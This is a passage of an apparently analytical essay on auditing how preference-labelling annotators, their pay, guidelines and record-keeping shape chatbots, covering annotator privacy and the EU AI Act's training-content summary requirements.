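Outsiders can run this audit on an open model if they pay for the labels. It would show how piece rates can affect a chatbot, but couldn't establish their effect on ChatGPT. Outsiders can also audit public preference data and retrain open models without parts of it. The Allen Institute (Ai2) quotes users of its models as saying they "didn't have to guess which parts of the pipeline contributed to a particular effect", because they could change one part and compare the result with the official checkpoints.

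Outsiders can study a closed chatbot by counting words in its answers, asking it survey questions and comparing versions, but they cannot tell from the answers alone whether a change came from new annotators, new instructions or a filter.

Only the developer can link its labels to the people who gave them, remove one group's labels from its training data and retrain, or search its reward signals. It could also randomise pay within its ordinary labelling work, which would add little cost because it already buys the labels. Even a developer may lack some of the records, since a contractor such as Scale AI may know how long a worker spent on a comparison but not share this. An independent auditor could write the analysis and have the developer and contractor run it on their combined records and release only the totals.

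### Records and their cost to workers

An audit of annotator effects is possible only if someone kept the right records during labelling. In 2022, Díaz and colleagues proposed CrowdWorkSheets, a framework for dataset makers to document how they designed the task, chose annotators and a platform, analysed the labels and plan to maintain the data. An audit also needs a record, for every label, of a code for the annotator, the date, the pay scheme, the version of the guidelines and the order in which the answers appeared.

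Dates and guideline versions help distinguish the effects of new guidelines from the effects of a change in annotators, which outsiders usually cannot do. If a company rewrote its guidelines in January and lost an annotation supplier in March, dated labels would show in which month preferences shifted. Annotator codes would show whether the annotators who stayed had changed their choices too.

These records could identify workers in a small pool even if codes replace their names. Two genders, five age bands, six countries and three levels of education make 180 combinations, so in a pool of forty, many people would share their combination with no one else. A colleague or employer could recognise them and read their judgements about abortion or religion. Developers can publish broader categories or group totals, and let auditors examine the detailed records under supervision.

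Employers could also use an audit against annotators. A repeated-item test can reveal confusing instructions, but a platform may use the same result to dismiss workers. Few of these methods require the keystrokes and mouse movements that Outlier allegedly collects. The time spent on each comparison would usually be enough to study whether annotators rush.

### What European law makes public

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) says the summary should cover every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, so preference labels fall within its scope. Developers that do not comply risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

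The required detail falls well short of what an audit needs. The notice describes sections on the model and the size of its data, data sources, and some aspects of data processing, but none of the items it describes covers who labelled the data, what they earned or what instructions they followed. Developers also need not disclose the exact mix of sources. They must name a private third-party dataset only if its existence is already public, and can otherwise describe it in general terms. This rule would probably cover labels from a contractor, so a developer could comply without naming the contractor.

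The summary may be more useful for studying how models inherit habits from other models. If a developer trained on text from another company's publicly available model, the Commission expects it to name that model. Outsiders would then know which older chatbots to check for the same habits, though not whose judgements had shaped them.
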